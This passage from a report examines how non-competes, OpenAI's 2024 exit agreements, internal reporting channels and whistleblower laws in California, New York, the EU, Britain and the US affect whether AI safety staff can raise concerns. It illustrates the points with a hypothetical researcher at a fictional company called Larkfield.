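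Non-compete terms stop employees from joining a rival for a period after leaving. According to Fortune (2025), companies have tried to keep AI researchers with strict non-competes and very high pay. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where non-competes are void for nearly all employees, so these terms matter much less there than at DeepMind's London office. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes of up to a year, often with full pay.

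A safety researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic under a year-long non-compete might miss the testing of several new models, so the non-compete makes her alternatives worse even if she is paid throughout. In Rusbult's theory, worse alternatives should make her less likely to speak up as well as less likely to leave. Her threat to leave is also less persuasive if her manager knows she can't start at a rival for a year. The non-compete doesn't forbid her to criticise the company, but her other duties to it may continue if she is formally still employed while she waits.

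### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's exit agreements became a scandal in May 2024. On 17 May, the day Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. The clause barred them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing equity that had already vested.

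Vested equity is pay for work already done, and many OpenAI employees held units worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Because the company was privately owned, they could usually cash these in only at sales it organised. Its documents allowed it to exclude former staff from those sales, so it could make their units almost useless without cancelling them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he stood to lose about $1.7 million, which he described as the great majority of his family's wealth. Few people could be expected to do the same, and readers of other former employees' statements from that period could not tell who was free to speak.

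Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Four days later Piper published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. They bore Altman's signature, though he may not have read them closely. Piper also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign the exit papers, which left them little time to find a lawyer.

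OpenAI then wrote to former employees, saying it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where those obligations were mutual, and said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers. It apologised for not changing the language sooner. Regulators received complaints about its agreements that summer.

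Nobody is known to have lost vested equity under these terms, but the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. In the calculation for Ines, once her shares had vested, leaving publicly was her best option, worth 25 at a 30% chance of success. If Larkfield could cancel those shares, worth 30, leaving publicly would be worth −5, while signing the exit agreement and leaving quietly would still be worth 15. She would still leave, but without saying why publicly.

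### Anthropic's current term

In July 2024 one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that some of the company's past severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said that Anthropic was removing the clauses, and that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had.

In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The right to disclose the clause rules out the secrecy that made OpenAI's agreement hard to discover.

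But Anthropic can use non-disparagement clauses for other subjects, and people may disagree about what counts as a safety concern. For example, a complaint that executives misled staff about the pause pledge could be a safety concern or a criticism of management. The company can also change the term, with its board's approval, by publishing a new version of the policy. A departing researcher would be better protected if her contract contained the same words.

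The term also doesn't mention confidentiality, which can silence people more thoroughly than a ban on criticism. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, examines laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that limited employers' power to use non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. It compares how workers' reviews of employers on Glassdoor changed in those states and in states without such laws. Where the laws changed, workers gave their employers lower ratings and wrote more about harassment. The most likely explanation is that they had already known about these problems and now felt freer to mention them.

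Laws of that kind would help safety staff less, because skipping a voluntary test or cutting a team's computing power is often legal. A former Anthropic researcher can say in public that she thinks the company tested a model badly, but if the test results are confidential, she may be unable to publish the evidence others would need to check her claim.

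## Reporting channels, whistleblowing and legal protection

A former researcher who can't publish confidential test results may still be free to show them to a regulator, and a current researcher can usually take them to the company's compliance office. Whether anyone uses these channels depends on what they expect to happen to the report and to themselves.

### What happens when people report

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Some studies asked people whether they would report wrongdoing, and others examined whether they had. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to intended reporting than to actual reporting. Surveys of breach similarly predict plans to leave much better than actual departures. If 80% of Larkfield's testers told a pollster they would report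 a shortened test, its board shouldn't count on 80% doing so.

The best predictors of retaliation (punishment for reporting) were features of the setting, such as whether managers supported the whistleblower. Retaliation seems to be common in cases that become public. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied large American companies accused of fraud. Among employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became known, 82% said the company had fired them, pressured them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities. These were national scandals, so the rate is probably much lower for people who quietly take a problem to a compliance office.

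The same study suggests that money affects who comes forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those elsewhere. Under American law, whistleblowers get a share of what the government recovers from companies that cheat it, and health-care companies send the government a lot of bills. None of the AI laws described below offers a reward, so a safety researcher who loses equity by reporting would usually get nothing to make up for it.

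A rise in internal reports may be a good sign for a company, even if executives see it as bad news. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of American companies had made through systems run by NAVEX, a compliance firm. Companies whose staff used the system more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years. Managers may have fixed problems before they reached court. But a company that listens to its staff may also be better run in other ways, so the reports themselves may not have prevented the lawsuits.

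Few researchers have directly tested whether a broken promise makes people blow the whistle. Whistleblowing is not among the eight outcomes that Zhao and colleagues pooled, or a main outcome in the later reviews. A broken promise could make reporting more or less likely. Anger gives people a motive to report, but people who think their employer has broken its promises also tend to trust it less, and someone who distrusts the executives has little reason to use a hotline they run. That person might go to a regulator instead, or give up. A good test would compare employees who had all seen the same wrongdoing but differed in whether they thought the employer had broken its promises.

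### Where a safety report goes

| Company | Who receives it | Anonymous reports | Retaliation | Route to the board | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (breaches of the RSP) | The Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one other executive | Yes | Forbidden | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | The board; public notice is optional |
| OpenAI | Compliance team, working with specialists | Yes | Forbidden | Compliance may refer a case to the board's safety committee | The person who reported it, in part |
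| Google DeepMind | Google's general compliance channels | Yes | Forbidden | No published route specific to AI safety | No regular publication |
| Meta | Meta's general compliance channels | Yes | Forbidden | No published route specific to AI safety | No regular publication |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic's rules are in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as the newest version on 2 December. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, decides how to interpret the policy, and receives reports that the company has broken it. These duties could conflict. If Ines worked there and thought a test had been too short, her report could reach the person who had approved the release.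 She could instead choose another executive who does not report to that officer. If her complaint concerned the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient would have to be a board member.

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that this channel covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published when AIWI wrote. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, the firm whose data Stubben and Welch used. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. In early 2026 Anthropic also began letting employees ask informally whether something might break the Responsible Scaling Policy, which should help those who aren't sure enough to accuse anyone.

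Employees can only report a breach they know about. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), all staff with regular clearance could see the company's risk reports without redactions. By version 3.4, the company guaranteed unredacted access to at least 200 employees and promised other regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. If the evidence of a breach is in a redacted passage, fewer people can now notice it.

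OpenAI's system covers more subjects, but the company handles them in two ways. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), misconduct includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a rule. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, except in unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An "AI safety concern" is a broader category that includes gaps in testing, weak safeguards and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. For these concerns, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.

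A complaint's category could therefore matter a lot. If Larkfield used the same rules, Ines's report that executives had knowingly released a model after six days of testing should lead to an investigation. In the third version of her story, the tests ran for the full three weeks and she disagreed with the executives about the results. The compliance team could then find that the executives had seen the results and close the matter without having to decide who was right about the risk. OpenAI warns staff that not every safety concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction, which is honest, since a compliance team can't settle a scientific disagreement.

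OpenAI started an anonymous hotline in April 2024, but its revised policy (OpenAI, 2026) still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and lists leaks to the media as misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

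Google and Meta have general codes of conduct with anonymous hotlines and bans on retaliation, but these were not designed around AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) scored company policies on several items, each out of 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had similar averages for different reasons. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy accessible but 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic got 0 for accessibility and 10 for the range of people protected. Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has revised its own whistleblowing policy, so the scores are out of date for both.

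According to the Future of Life Institute's mid-2026 *AI Safety Index*, Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI reported a private policy that applied only to its own employees. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

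Anonymity can also offer little protection when few people know about a breach. In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance of success was worth 10 to Ines but she would lose 20 by objecting, so she said nothing. Suppose she reports anonymously and loses the 20 only if her managers guess who she is. If four people, including Ines, knew about the shortened test and the managers guess at random, her expected loss is 5 and the report is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her. If only two people knew, her expected loss is 10 and the report is worth nothing to her. The most serious breaches may also be the ones that the fewest people know about, in which case a hotline would give the least protection to staff who report them.

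### Whether staff know and trust the channels

No known survey shows what share of safety staff trust their employer's reporting channels. Some of the AI company insiders interviewed for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal to developers, did not know about the internal channels or did not trust them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing campaign may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common either problem is.

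AIWI has announced an anonymous survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but is not known to have published any results. Such a survey is hard to run because the organisers must check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. AIWI plans to recruit through known routes, watch for suspicious patterns in how people fill in the form, and ask small questions that only insiders could easily answer. But employees who fear their company's monitoring might not open the survey, and the results would then make staff look more trusting than they are.

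According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, at least one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. The article does not name the company.

Earlier whistleblowers' experiences probably affect trust as well. AIWI reviewed six named cases in AI and technology and found that all six people had tried internal channels before going outside, and that each case led to some change at the company. Six well-known cases can't show how often reporting works, because people seldom hear about complaints that achieved nothing. But they do suggest that whistleblowers don't generally skip internal channels.

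### The 2024 complaint and claims of retaliation

In July 2024 the Washington Post obtained a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the whistleblowers said that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and that the agreements made workers give up their right to rewards for doing so.

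The complaint about employees' access to regulators is more serious than the one about non-disparagement clauses in OpenAI's exit papers. A ban on public criticism may be legal, but an SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, from obstructing a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. It added that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, which did not address the complaint about regulators. The SEC is not known to have brought a case. OpenAI's 2026 policy addresses the complaint by allowing employees to report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first.

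The best-known claim of retaliation at OpenAI came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team whom the company fired in April 2024. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. The company's stated reason was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure.

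Without the company's records, outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed an employee for reporting a concern or for other conduct. Both can also be part of the reason, because an employer annoyed by a complaint may look harder at the employee's other conduct. If the report contributed to the dismissal, laws against retaliation often require the employer to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

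Timnit Gebru's case at Google has the same difficulty. Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, objected in 2020 when executives blocked a research paper about the risks of large language models. AIWI notes that her manager had already approved the paper. She says Google fired her. Google said that the paper did not meet its standards and that it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. By that account, she had threatened to resign, which was the way of speaking up that had the worst results in the Dutch cases.

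### Talking to evaluators inside the company

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They could become the easiest people for a worried researcher to approach, because they understand the work, have some independence from her managers and may sit nearby. But neither company is known to have published rules on what employees may tell the evaluators.

The nearest published terms concern the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk reports. These reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. This freedom doesn't settle whether an employee may show a reviewer a message in which an executive cut a test short. By AIWI's reading, evaluation organisations may also be able to use Anthropic's internal reporting channel, so a reviewer who heard about a breach could perhaps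 report it there.

OpenAI treats disclosing confidential information to a third party without authorisation as misconduct. Talking to evaluators about the work the company hired them to assess is presumably authorised, but talking to them about a different project might not be. Laws that protect reports to the authorities would not usually cover these conversations, because evaluators are not regulators. Until the companies publish clear terms, a cautious researcher should assume she is free to answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed assessment, but should get advice before volunteering anything else.

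### California's law

The staff who signed the 2024 open letter wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. At the time, an AI company could usually break its own safety policy without breaking any law. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must now publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

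SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Ines would qualify, and so would most of the people this report calls safety staff. Coxon, who trained models, might not have qualified, and Hitzig, who worked on advertising, almost certainly would not have. The law does not cover contractors. However, an older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager, so a salesperson who learned that the company had ignored its framework could probably rely on that.

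A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

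The second ground can protect some people who merely disagree with their employer. In the third version of the Larkfield story, the company has followed its policy, but Ines can still report the danger if it is serious enough and her reading of the test results is reasonable, even if that reading turns out to be wrong.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are therefore partly a legal duty, so it couldn't end them just by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly aggregate information about the reports received, which should give outsiders their first official evidence of how often safety staff make such reports.

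### When the company rewrites the rule

Suppose Larkfield is a large developer and the framework it publishes under SB 53 requires three weeks of testing. If its executives release a model after six days of testing, they break the law, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. Ines can report them even if the model turns out to be harmless.

If Larkfield openly replaces the rule with a weaker one in March and follows the new rule in May, the change is not itself a violation, even if Ines relied on the old rule when she took the job. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Ines could still report Larkfield if it missed that deadline or made a materially misleading statement about its safety practices. She could also report a catastrophic danger.

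Because the company has 30 days to publish a change, Larkfield's executives could adopt a weaker rule on 1 June, release the model on 5 June and publish the change on 30 June. Larkfield would have broken its promise by the standard used earlier in this report, but its lawyers could argue that it had followed the framework as amended. The attorney general could reply that the published version was still in force, or that leaving it on the website was misleading. No court is known to have decided the point. Anthropic's policy is stricter, because the company promises to publish changes on or before the day they take effect.

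A company's public safety policy may also be separate from the framework it uses to comply with the law. In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it addressed the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. An employee who finds a breach of the policy therefore has to check whether the compliance framework contains the same rule. If it doesn't, Anthropic's internal channel covers her report, but SB 53's provision on reporting violations of the Act may not.

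Vague wording also makes breaches harder to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, with results ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of three weeks of testing, so fines for broken promises give companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

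A developer can also openly change a rule because it has failed to follow it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline and was extending the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. The lapse was small and the explanation sensible. Under a law like SB 53, the new interval would apply to later tests but wouldn't erase the earlier breach.

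### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It has no whistleblower provisions, so staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects current and former employees and some contractors who report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The answers for Larkfield should be much the same as in California, though the New York law covers more than safety staff and sets no 50-person threshold for danger.

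The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to OpenAI's policy, it covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and people who help someone report. They can use internal channels or go directly to the authorities, including the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

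A company that ignores its own policy may well break European law, though not automatically. Developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and can show compliance by following a code of practice that requires a safety framework. Because this duty doesn't depend on the company's promises, rewriting the framework is less of a defence than in California. If Larkfield's new six-day test left a serious risk unmanaged, an employee could report that, even though Larkfield had changed the rule openly. The protection is much less useful to someone in San Francisco, since a European court is unlikely to be able to stop a dismissal there.

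DeepMind's London staff fall outside the EU rules. Britain's whistleblowing law protects workers who reasonably believe their report is in the public interest and shows a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to somebody's health or safety. It also overrides any contract term that would prevent such a report, so the clause in DeepMind researchers' contracts that bans them for life from expressing negative opinions can't lawfully stop one.

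The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements after the 2024 complaint, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

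| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | Company ignores its safety policy | Company openly rewrites it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Breaches of the Act; catastrophic danger | Reportable if the rule is in the legal framework | Usually not, unless the change is unpublished or misleading, or the danger is catastrophic |
| New York, RAISE Act with general law, from 2027 | Current and former employees; some contractors | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific public danger | Reportable if the rule is in the legal framework | Usually not, unless there is such a danger |
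| EU, AI Act with whistleblower directive | Nearly anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Reportable if it may breach the duty to manage risk | Same test |
| US federal bill, not in force | Current and former employees; contractors | Federal violations; security failures; unanswered serious danger | Only if it also meets one of these tests | Same test |

These laws mostly protect reports to managers and public authorities. The EU and Britain protect public disclosure only under strict conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, and SB 53 does not cover it. The employees who spoke anonymously to Axios about unreleased models might have been legally protected if they had taken the same concerns to California's attorney general, but they had much less protection when speaking to a reporter. The attorney general may have been less useful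 to them, though, if they wanted a public debate about whether to keep training such models.

These laws also might not have covered the clearest case of a broken promise at an AI company. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power in a public announcement and a recruitment drive, not in a safety framework. If a developer withheld promised computing power today, a researcher in California could report it if the pledge also appeared in the company's framework, or if she reasonably believed that the shortage had created a catastrophic danger. Otherwise, she would have to try to persuade her managers and decide what to do if they refused.
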